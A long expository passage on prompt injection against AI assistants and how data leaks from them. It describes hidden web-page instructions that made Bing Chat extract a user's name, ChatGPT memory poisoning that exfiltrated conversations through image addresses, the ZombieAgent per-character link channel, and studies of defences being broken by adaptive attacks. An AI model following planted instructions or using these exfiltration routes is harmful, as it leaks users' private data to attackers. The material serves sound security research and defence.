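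They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page a user had open in the browser. They hid instructions in the code of a web page, where a visitor would not see them. One set told the assistant to find out the user's real name without arousing suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather, and the assistant answered, then asked about his plans and his work. When he mentioned that he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his own name. The instructions stated only the goal, and the model came up with the questions itself.

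Greshake and colleagues demonstrate these attacks but do not measure how often they succeed. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked much less well when they placed it inside larger programs. Still, the demonstrations show that attacks can arrive through the data a model reads, and one finding suggests that this route was less well guarded than the direct one. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but let the same prompts through when they arrived in a web page.

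Suppose the manager asks for a summary of the four suppliers' e-mails, and one supplier has added a line to his e-mail asking the assistant to look up Martin Weber's salary and send it to him. If the model follows that line, it writes two tool calls. The reference monitor allows the first because the access matrix permits the manager to see Martin's salary, and it allows the second because she may send a message to anyone. Both checks work as designed, but the supplier learns Martin's salary even though the matrix gives him no permissions.

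### Hostile users and hostile correspondents

Many discussions of prompt injection don't distinguish between two situations that need different defences. In one, a company puts a chatbot on a public website and the person typing is the adversary. In the other, a person uses an assistant for her own work and is the victim of an adversary whose text the assistant reads.

Confusion over terms has made this worse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, an attempt to get past the safety rules built into the model, for example to obtain a dangerous recipe. By his definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text. NIST, the United States standards agency, has separate sections for direct and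 indirect prompt injection and files jailbreaking under the direct kind. Willison calls this a misclassification in his posts tagged "promptinjection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that developers who think the term means jailbreaking often ignore prompt injection, because they see an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem. They may then build an e-mail assistant without considering what a stranger could write to it.

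Hostile users began using the attack within days of it being named. A recruitment start-up ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten the president and accuse a senator of being a serial killer. The AI Incident Database records the episode. It embarrassed the start-up, but the bot had no powers that an attacker could usefully exploit. An attack on a sales chatbot that can grant discounts could do more harm.

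Access control helps a lot against hostile users. If the software around the model limits each tool call to what the user is allowed to do, a customer who takes complete control of the shop's chatbot can still see only his own orders and ordinary prices. The rules that Planas and colleagues wrote for scripted bots could set these limits, if the software checks them at the tool call. The company would still have to worry about what the chatbot says in public, and it shouldn't put secrets in the bot's instructions.

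The same limit does little to help the manager. She has logged in correctly, and the assistant is using her permissions, which are what the supplier wants. Better authentication would change nothing, since nobody is impersonating her. Her company needs a way to take into account who wrote the text that led to a request, which the access matrix does not record.

One system can face both threats. An employee may try to persuade a workplace assistant to reveal a colleague's pay, and the same employee may later open an e-mail containing instructions that make the assistant act against his interests.

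### An "inherently confusable deputy"

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. He had noticed that experienced web security people often assumed the two attacks were alike. He considers that assumption dangerous because it leads them to expect a fix like the parameterised query.

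He grants that prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection. When a job applicant hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's model to approve him, he is trying to get data treated as an instruction, as a SQL attacker does. But a database processes commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that existing difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training it to prefer the developer's instructions, or marking which text is data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He concludes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

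David C proposes that engineers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy that engineers could repair, but they should expect a language model to stay confusable and design the system with that in mind. They should assume that a successful attacker can do anything the model's tools can do, and use ordinary software to limit those tools. If the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

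In Hardy's case, each piece of the compiler's code that wrote a file always needed the same authority, so a programmer could tie the right one to each request, and the attacker could influence only a filename. When the workplace assistant sends a message, by contrast, no programmer has written a line of code for that particular request. The model produced the call from everything in its context window, and there is no dependable record of which sentence led to it. The company could require the model to declare on whose behalf it is acting, as Tymshare's extra system call let the compiler do, but the supplier's text can influence that declaration too.

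Part of Hardy's remedy carries over. The software can make every tool call with the manager's authority instead of the assistant's own broad access to the payroll database. A hostile e-mail in her mailbox then cannot expose the managing director's salary. It can still expose Martin Weber's, because this measure separates the manager's authority from the company's but doesn't stop the assistant from confusing the supplier's instructions with hers.

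David C's step from "no inherent distinction" to "perhaps never" is less well supported. Memory chips don't distinguish instructions from data either, but engineers added a mark that the processor checks. Some researchers are attempting something similar inside language models. An ordinary model turns a word into the same list of numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numbers for data, which marks every token from the model's first layer onwards. Models altered in this way were better at keeping instructions and data apart. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had earlier proposed a formal definition of this separation and a way to estimate it, so researchers can at least measure progress. But a processor's circuits prevent it from running marked memory, whereas a model still has to learn how to treat marked tokens. A higher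 separation score therefore doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query does.

"Perhaps never" is a forecast about models roughly like today's, and the record so far supports it. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences and got past all of them, most with a success rate above 90%. He also quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, calling prompt injection an unsolved problem. In December 2025, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, OpenAI said the attacks were unlikely ever to disappear completely and compared them to scams, which people can reduce but not abolish. Six months later Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a similar judgement from Ariel Fogel of OWASP,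 which publishes guidance on software security.

Someone building an assistant today should therefore plan for a model that an attacker can sometimes control. David C repeats a proposal to lower the model's privileges, whenever it reads someone's text, to those of the person who wrote the text. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person who proposed this admitted it would "massively limit" what such assistants can do.

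### Instructions that the user wants the assistant to follow

Language models would still differ from SQL databases even if somebody invented a perfect slot for data. A name in a payroll query has no legitimate reason to act as a command, so a database can treat it only as data without losing any useful function. But a document given to an assistant may contain instructions that the user wants it to follow. An employee may ask the assistant to arrange a trip according to the company's travel policy, which may include instructions to notify the travel desk and use certain wording. An assistant that treated the policy only as data could summarise it but could not carry it out.

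According to Willison, language models are both useful and vulnerable because they follow instructions in whatever they read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of an assistant that learns to use an unfamiliar service from a web page, which requires following directions its user never saw. A ban on following instructions found in data would prevent this. The paper suggests that a system should first identify new instructions and then decide which ones the assistant may follow.

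Web browsers already run programs from many sites, but they confine each one so that a script in an advertisement cannot take over the page around it. This works because the browser tracks which address each script came from and enforces the limits regardless of what the script does. An assistant has neither advantage, because it cannot reliably trace an instruction to its source, and the usual way to confine an instruction is to train the model to give it less weight.

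Separating instructions from data would also fail to stop some attacks. Suppose the manager tells her assistant to send the signed contract to the address in the supplier's latest e-mail. If an impostor wrote that e-mail, the assistant can follow her instruction exactly, obey nobody else, and still send the contract to the wrong person.

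## Attempts to make the model keep instructions and data apart, 2023–2026

Martin Weber's salary would have stayed inside the company if the manager's assistant had treated the supplier's added line as text to summarise rather than as an instruction. Researchers have tried to get models to do this by marking the text a model reads, training the model on marked text, and having a second model screen the text. Each method can make attacks fail more often, but none adds a component that refuses a forbidden action regardless of what the model writes.

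### Marking the untrusted text

The cheapest approach changes only the input. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, call it spotlighting. The software marks a document before the model reads it, and the developer's instructions explain the mark and tell the model not to obey anything in marked text. They tried three kinds of mark:

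- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words.
- Encoding rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which a capable model can read.

With datamarking, a sentence from a supplier's e-mail would reach the model like this:

```
The^invoice^for^May^is^attached
```

Delimiters have the same weakness as the quotation marks Goodside suggested in 2022. An attacker who learns the symbol can type it and make the document appear to end early. Datamarking is harder to imitate because the signal runs through the whole text. Hines and colleagues suggest using a character that ordinary text never contains, so that the software can delete any copies the attacker has typed before marking the text. ASIDE later applied a similar idea inside the model.

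The researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction more than half the time when summarising, and a plain warning against such instructions hardly helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding did because GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes in decoding. The researchers therefore recommended encoding only for stronger models. The planted instructions were all variations on one simple attack, and nobody had rewritten them to get around the marks.

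Another simple defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result. The model then reads the manager's request for a summary again after the supplier's text, just before it continues.

### Training on separated inputs

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) set out in *StruQ* to build the equivalent of a parameterised query. They trace the problem back to telephone networks that sent control signals over the same line as callers' voices. A 2600-hertz tone signalled to the exchange that a caller had hung up, and people got free calls by playing that tone into the handset. Telephone companies eventually fixed this by separating the signals from the speech.

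In StruQ, the developer supplies the instruction and the data separately. A small program, the front end, joins them with reserved separator tokens and removes anything in the data that could be mistaken for a separator. StruQ also fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. In some examples, the data contains an extra instruction, and the model is trained to answer without following it.

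The front end is ordinary code, so it can reliably keep real separators out of the data, but the model's response to the text after the separator still depends on what it has learned. In the researchers' tests on Llama, an open model from Meta, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Two automated methods that refine an attack against the model each succeeded 97% of the time before the training. Afterwards, one succeeded 9% of the time and the other 58%.

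Some of the same researchers thought that StruQ's training was incomplete because it shows the model the right answer but never the wrong one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore give the model both. Each training input *x* contains a real request and an injected one. The good answer responds to the real request and the bad answer to the injected one. Training minimises this quantity:

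```
loss = −log σ( β·log[π(good|x) / π₀(good|x)]
             − β·log[π(bad|x)  / π₀(bad|x)] )
```

Here π(good|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the good answer, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the bad answer less likely. In the researchers' tests, the handwritten attacks no longer worked, and the optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

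### Ranking the sources

A model that ignores every instruction in its data cannot carry out the company's travel policy. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed a more flexible rule based on the ranking of developer, user and tools that chat tags now convey. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar.

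The OpenAI researchers generated examples of both cases. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces in messages of different rank, and trained the model to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. But this first version treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, so it did not help with documents like the travel policy.

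Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and reported that its robustness improved by up to 63%. The model also resisted some kinds of attack it had not been trained on, but it refused more harmless requests written to look like attacks. They expected that powerful attacks would still work. OpenAI later used the method in a commercial model, GPT-4o mini.

Wallace and colleagues compared the ranking of instructions to privilege levels in an operating system. The core of the operating system runs in the processor's kernel mode, in which a program can do anything. Other programs run in user mode, in which the processor refuses certain operations, and must ask the core to do these for them. Wallace and colleagues wrote that language models run every instruction as if it were in kernel mode, and that a ranking would correct this.

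The comparison describes the policy well, but an operating system also enforces its policy. The processor stores the current mode where an ordinary program cannot change it, and checks the mode whenever a program attempts a restricted operation. The result of that check doesn't depend on the program's contents. In a language model, the same network that processes the supplier's e-mail also determines how much weight to give it. This design fails two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The mechanism is not tamper-proof, since the attacker's text passes through it, and a network with billions of parameters is far too large to verify completely.

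Training on ranks also makes correct labelling more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to favour privileged labels will give more influence to any text that carries one. If the surrounding software mistakenly labels a supplier's e-mail as a developer's message, the training makes the model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions in that e-mail. The code that assigns labels is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

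More recent work has made the rankings finer. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and describes them as a lattice, the structure that Denning used for information flow. Lower-level text must not override a higher-level rule, and training penalizes violations more heavily the higher the rule. This makes violations less likely but does not block them, whereas a system that follows Denning's scheme refuses any flow the lattice forbids.

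### Screening with a second model

A company can also put a classifier between the mailbox and the assistant. This is usually a smaller model that labels text as safe or suspicious, and the company can add it without retraining the assistant.

The same words can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote them. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is normal from the user but an attack when hidden in a document. A classifier that flags every request will also flag much ordinary business mail. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter that looks for improbable strings of text. They set it to reject 1% of harmless texts, which they considered a high rate. At that rate, an assistant that reads 200 harmless e-mails a day would reject about two of them.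 The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Another classifier they tested compares the user's request with the model's response, without access to the untrusted text, and flags a response that does not follow from the request. If the manager asks for a summary of supplier mail and the assistant looks up a salary, the mismatch is obvious. It is harder to detect if she has asked the assistant to do whatever the suppliers need.

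### AgentDojo

A defence is useless if it stops attacks by stopping the assistant from working, so tests have to measure both how well it stops attacks and how well the assistant still works. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that many later studies use, simulates four settings: an office with e-mail and calendars, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank.

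The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, which are attacker's goals, such as getting the model to send him a security code. The software hides the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as an incoming e-mail. Pairing every user task with every injection task from the same setting gives 629 cases. The collection has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations.

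After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want a language model as the judge, because an attack that fooled the assistant might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the assistant completes when nobody attacks it.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful besides.
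- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the attacker gets what he wanted.

SecAlign's later history shows why attack success rate alone is not enough to judge a defense. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the SecAlign approach to a larger Llama model and got an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo. But the model completed only 15.5% of the user tasks, compared with 59.8% before the training. In one case, a user asked it to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment, and it returned an empty reply.

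The cause was SecAlign's training examples, which always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, and in AgentDojo that was often the user's request. When the researchers put about half of the injections at the beginning instead, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. A model can therefore pass a security test by learning a different rule from the one its developers intended.

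In the original AgentDojo experiments, more capable models were often easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried. Several defences, tested on OpenAI's GPT-4o, made the assistant better at its ordinary work, perhaps by drawing attention to the user's request. A screening classifier made the assistant much worse at that work because it raised false alarms.

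One of the most effective measures was a tool filter. The model chose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted text and could use only those. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. The filter is a form of least privilege, since an assistant that only has to summarise mail doesn't need the function that sends it. In 17% of the cases, however, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

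AgentDojo has few tasks in which a document contains instructions that the assistant ought to follow. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks that require the assistant to change its plan. A defence that ignores every instruction in a document should do badly on AgentDyn.

### Attackers who know the defence

Cryptographers have assumed since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle, that the enemy knows how a system works. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design extends this assumption to computer security. Most tests of prompt injection defences were too easy by this standard, because they reused a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed.

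In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the tests with attackers who could adapt. This is the study Willison reported, and it covered twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The ten included spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, four screening classifiers and MELON. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the same tool calls appear again, they probably came from the documents.

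For each defence, the researchers used programs that propose an attack, observe the result and try to improve on it. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but these attackers usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. StruQ failed in every case they tried. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was about 2%, and the new attacks raised it to 96%.

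The following figures from Nasr and colleagues are for two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The adaptive attack ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts at each.

| Defence | User tasks completed without attack (Gemini) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini) | Adaptive attack succeeds (Gemini) | Adaptive attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
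| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The paper reports that against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%. The 1% comes from spotlighting on top of the Meta-SecAlign model, where adaptive attacks succeeded 99% of the time. On Gemini, spotlighting barely affected the fixed attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence, and spotlighting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The researchers conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness,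 which fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-5 Mini results. They also expected that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini.

In the fixed column an attack gets one attempt per case, whereas in the adaptive column it counts as a success if any of its 800 attempts works. On Gemini the adaptive attack usually needed far fewer, with a median of 14 for the cases it solved under spotlighting. The attacking program could also see the assistant's responses and the classifiers' confidence scores. A supplier who e-mails the manager sees neither, but he may be able to practise on his own copy of the same product.

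The contest produced similar results. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. Yet most individual submissions failed. In the challenge with spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, fewer than one in a hundred worked.

Nasr and colleagues did not test designs that fix the assistant's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of the attacks would certainly have failed. Those designs rely on enforcement outside the model and limit which tasks the assistant can do.

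### How Google hardened Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the same problem from a developer's side. They continuously attacked the company's own models and trained them on the successful attacks. In the main scenario, a user asks for help with e-mail or a calendar, and hidden text instructs the model to send the user's private information to an outsider. Finding a highly successful attack on one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost less than $10.

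To train Gemini 2.5, the Gemini team generated thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses in which the model continued with the user's task. They left some tools, including the calendar function, out of the training to test whether it generalized. They then ran 1,799 attack prompts developed against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

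The new model did less well when attackers could adapt to it. In the e-mail scenario, the strongest of three automated methods succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. In the calendar scenario, its success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The rate for a method that relies on strings of random-looking text fell from 98.6% to zero in the same scenario, so the training worked much better against some attacks than others. The team wrote that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

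Adding a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, reduced the figure from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the older model's figure was higher, at 10.8%. But the warning would interfere when a user wants to share private information, such as a passport number with a travel agent. Google tested the model alone, without the further safeguards in its products.

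These are a developer's own figures for a model from spring 2025, so they don't show the rates for assistants in use in late 2026. A newer figure is comparable only if the test gave attackers the same number of attempts and the same chance to adapt. The comparison also depends on whether the developer tested the model alone or the complete product.

### What a lower rate is worth

The best argument for these defences is that they make attacks harder with little added work, delay or loss of usefulness. Datamarking takes a few lines of code. The final Meta-SecAlign model lost at most 2.7 percentage points on eight tests of usefulness, and a trained defence adds no delay when the model runs. Gemini 2.5 kept pace with other leading models on a public ranking of general ability. Even Nasr and colleagues, who got past every classifier they tried, consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers.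 Screening is the main exception to the small loss of usefulness, since some classifiers made the assistant fail at nearly half the tasks it could otherwise do.

A model that ignores instructions embedded in data 99 times out of 100 will rarely cause trouble by accident, for example when a forwarded manual contains an instruction meant for a human reader. An attacker, however, can keep trying. If each of his e-mails has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give him about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One success is enough to reveal what Martin Weber earns, so a 1% rate is still too high for the company to let the assistant combine salary lookups with outgoing mail.

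## Information leaks through replies, memory and network traffic, 2023–2026

The company could disable its assistant's mail function whenever the assistant has read a salary. That would stop the supplier's attack, but a salary can get out in other ways. The assistant may include it in a reply to the wrong colleague, or give several answers that are harmless individually but together reveal it. A link or picture in a reply may carry it to a stranger's server. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic may work out what the manager is asking about. Security researchers had already encountered other forms of these leaks in Lampson's confinement problem, statistical databases and encrypted connections.

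### Secrets in the context window

Developers often give a model instructions that they don't want users to read, such as the rules for granting discounts. In 2022, Willison showed that a user could get GPT-3 to print such instructions. In February 2023, within days of Bing Chat launching, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to print its hidden instructions. They included the assistant's internal name, Sydney, and an order not to disclose it.

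An order to keep a secret is unreliable for the same reason as a warning against prompt injection. The network that reads the secret also writes the reply, and no separate component records which words of the reply depend on which words of the input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that, for information-flow control, the surrounding software can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of every source the model read. If a salary was in the context window when the model wrote a reply, the software has to treat the reply as salary information, even if it is about the weather.

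A filter on the replies can search for the exact text of a secret, but it will miss the secret if the model translates or paraphrases it. A reply can also reveal a secret without containing it. Suppose Martin Weber's salary of 54,000 is in the context window, with an instruction never to state it. A colleague who assumes the salary is between 0 and 128,000 asks whether Martin earns more than 64,000, and the assistant says no. The colleague then asks about 32,000, then 48,000. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers narrow the salary to a band of 1,000.

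Developers should therefore assume that anyone who can talk to the assistant can read its context window. This assumption applies the 1975 principle of open design to the assistant's instructions. Developers should write the instructions so that publication would be embarrassing at worst, and keep passwords in the surrounding software, which can use them without showing them to the model.

When an assistant searches documents, the software should run the search with the user's permissions, so that files the user may not see never reach the context window. If the search runs with the assistant's own broad permissions, and the instructions tell the model to withhold whatever the user may not see, access control depends on the model following those instructions.

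### Answers that add up to a salary

Statistical offices have long published totals while keeping individual records confidential. In the 1970s, researchers studied how someone could infer a person's record from those totals, and the same arithmetic works in a chat.

Suppose the company lets its budget planners ask for the total pay of any group of staff, but not for an individual salary. A planner asks what the five people in sales earn together, and the assistant answers 250,000. She then asks for the total without Martin Lindqvist and gets 205,000. Martin therefore earns 45,000, although the access matrix permits both questions and neither answer contains an individual salary.

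A minimum group size does not prevent this, since the groups have five and four members. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz described a general way around such minimums, which they called a tracker. The questioner adds extra people to a group that is too small, then subtracts them with a second question.

Query auditing addresses the problem by checking each new question against the answers already given. For totals, the auditor can write each question as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each person in the group:

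```
              Anna  Ben  Clara  David  Martin     total
question 1      1    1     1      1      1      250,000
question 2      1    1     1      1      0      205,000
difference      0    0     0      0      1       45,000
```

The auditor refuses a question if the rows could be added, subtracted or multiplied by constants to leave a single person. It has to check all the rows together, because three totals can reveal a salary that no two of them would. If Anna and Ben together earn 90,000, Ben and Martin 95,000, and Anna and Martin 85,000, then Martin earns half of 95,000 + 85,000 − 90,000, which is again 45,000. The same three totals also reveal Anna's and Ben's salaries.

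Refusals can leak information too. Suppose three people earn 150,000 in total and the planner asks for the highest of their salaries. If it is 60,000, the auditor can answer, because the planner still can't tell who earns it. If it is 50,000, all three must earn exactly 50,000, so the auditor refuses, and the planner can infer this from the refusal. To avoid this, the auditor has to decide whether to answer based on the questions and the earlier answers, without looking at the new answer.

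Auditing also means that earlier answers limit which later queries the system can answer. Five independent totals of five people's salaries reveal every salary, so the auditor can never answer more than four. The first user may use up all four, leaving no further independent totals for anyone else.

Auditing depends on knowing exactly which group and which quantity each question concerned. A scripted assistant stores both in its slots. A language model may instead answer from documents, for example by saying that the sales budget rose by about a tenth when David joined. That answer reveals something about David's pay but can't be recorded as a row of ones and zeros. The planner may also describe the group indirectly, as everyone in sales who works on Fridays, or ask for a comparison instead of a number.

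The relevant history also extends beyond one conversation. Two planners can ask one question each and combine the answers. Someone who knows her own salary can subtract it from a total. If Martin leaves the company, asking the same plainly worded question before and after his departure reveals his pay.

The company can recover part of the classical protection by making one function the only source of pay statistics. The model would pass it a list of employees, and the function would audit each request against all users' past requests. The pay records and documents that discuss them would have to stay out of the planners' context windows. Another approach, differential privacy, adds random noise to each answer so no answer depends much on any one person. Planners then get approximate totals, and the system still has to limit the number of questions, because someone who asks often enough can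 average out the noise.

### Addresses that carry data

When a program fetches a web page, it sends the page's address to the server, whose owner can read it in a log. An attacker who controls a server can therefore collect data, such as someone's salary, by getting a model to include it in the address of a link or picture. The program that displays the model's reply fetches the picture without anyone clicking. Chat services such as Slack and Discord also fetch the links that people post, to show a preview, and Willison (2024) pointed out that this can leak data in the same way.

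Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the picture leak to OpenAI in April 2023. According to his post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI added a check in December that judged whether an address was safe to display. The check ran in the program on the user's device, and at first only the web version had it, so the iPhone app stayed vulnerable. The later apps for Android and Mac shipped with the same flaw.

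Meanwhile, ChatGPT had gained a memory, which stores notes about the user for later conversations. Rehberger showed in May 2024 that a web page could get ChatGPT to write a false note. OpenAI closed his report as a matter of model safety rather than security. In June he combined this flaw with one that leaked data through image addresses. When the user asked ChatGPT to read a malicious page, the page planted a note with instructions to attach the conversation to the address of an invisible image in every later reply. From then on, the Mac app sent everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered to the attacker's server, even in new conversations.

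In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the Mac app by closing the route by which data left it, but web pages could still plant false notes in ChatGPT's memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies the planted note as tampering with the trusted computing base, since ChatGPT treats its memory as a reliable record of the user's preferences. The missing check in the apps was also a failure of complete mediation, because each app had to apply the check itself and a developer could leave it out.

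### Thirty-seven fixed addresses

OpenAI later barred ChatGPT from changing web addresses, so it could open only links it had been given in full. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* connects this measure with ShadowLeak, an earlier attack in which a single e-mail made ChatGPT's research agent send out data from the user's mailbox.

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes a way around the new rule against altering links. The attacker's e-mail contained 37 complete addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space, with instructions to spell out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order. ChatGPT never altered a link, and no single request contained anything that a filter could recognise as private. The user only had to ask ChatGPT for help with her mail to trigger the attack. Radware had reported the flaw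 in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

The capacity of such a channel is easy to calculate. A choice among *k* equally likely options carries log₂ *k* bits of information, so each visit carries at most:

```
log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits
```

"martin weber 54000" has 18 characters, so sending it takes 18 visits, which can carry about 94 bits in total. That is slow for a computer network, but a salary contains very little data.

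OpenAI described a stronger rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT may automatically fetch only those addresses, which are unlikely to contain one user's secrets because they were already public. For any other address, the software tells the assistant to try a different site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI chose this rule over a list of trusted websites because many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, and such a list could cause so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

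This rule deals with addresses that contain data, but the choice between two public addresses still carries one bit. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that a moderately large blog has enough indexed pages for each letter of an alphabet to have its own page, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the problem. With 4,096 indexed pages, each visit would carry 12 bits. Rehberger suggests that the software should store pages it has fetched, or refuse to visit the same page twice in a session. He had not tested whether OpenAI already does this.

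A ban on repeat visits would reduce how much data can leak through this channel but would not stop the leak. With 37 addresses, an attacker who sees the order of the visits can receive at most about 145 bits per session. If the requests arrive in no reliable order, the attacker learns only which pages the assistant opened, at most 37 bits. Both limits exceed the roughly 20 bits needed to send a salary of up to six digits.

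### Ordinary browsing as a signal

All these attacks use planted text to instruct the model to send something. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that an assistant's ordinary choices can reveal the user's question even when nobody asks it to send private data.

In one example, a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. While researching this, the assistant opens a medical page to which the attacker has added a link to his own site. That site links to one page on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms, and the assistant opens the one on mechanisms because it suits the question. This page links to others on immune response and pathogenesis, and the assistant opens the one on immune response. The attacker learns that the user is interested in immune responses, although he has never seen the question and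 the assistant has sent no private text.

Liang and colleagues compared six signals that a server could observe, including the order, timing and number of requests. The attack worked best when the assistant chose one of four pages. The attacker then inferred the right option in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal, compared with 58.6% when relying on timing. A choice among four pages reveals at most two bits, so the researchers built a program that combines the results of successively narrower questions over many visits.

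Researchers tested the attack on four assistants with 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the attacker misses concepts or infers wrong ones. The attack scored 0.89 on average and needed about 6.5 probes per question. In longer conversations, it reconstructed user profiles with a score of 0.80. Four defences, including spotlighting, changed the results by less than 0.03. Spotlighting had no instruction to block because the assistant was choosing a useful link.

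In their own defence, the software retrieves a fixed amount of material that does not depend on the user's private information, and the assistant selects what it needs from the local copy. This lowered the scores for questions and for profiles to 0.39. The defence resembles Lampson's remedy for covert channels and is similarly wasteful, because the assistant has to download pages it will never use.

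### Checks that missed a route

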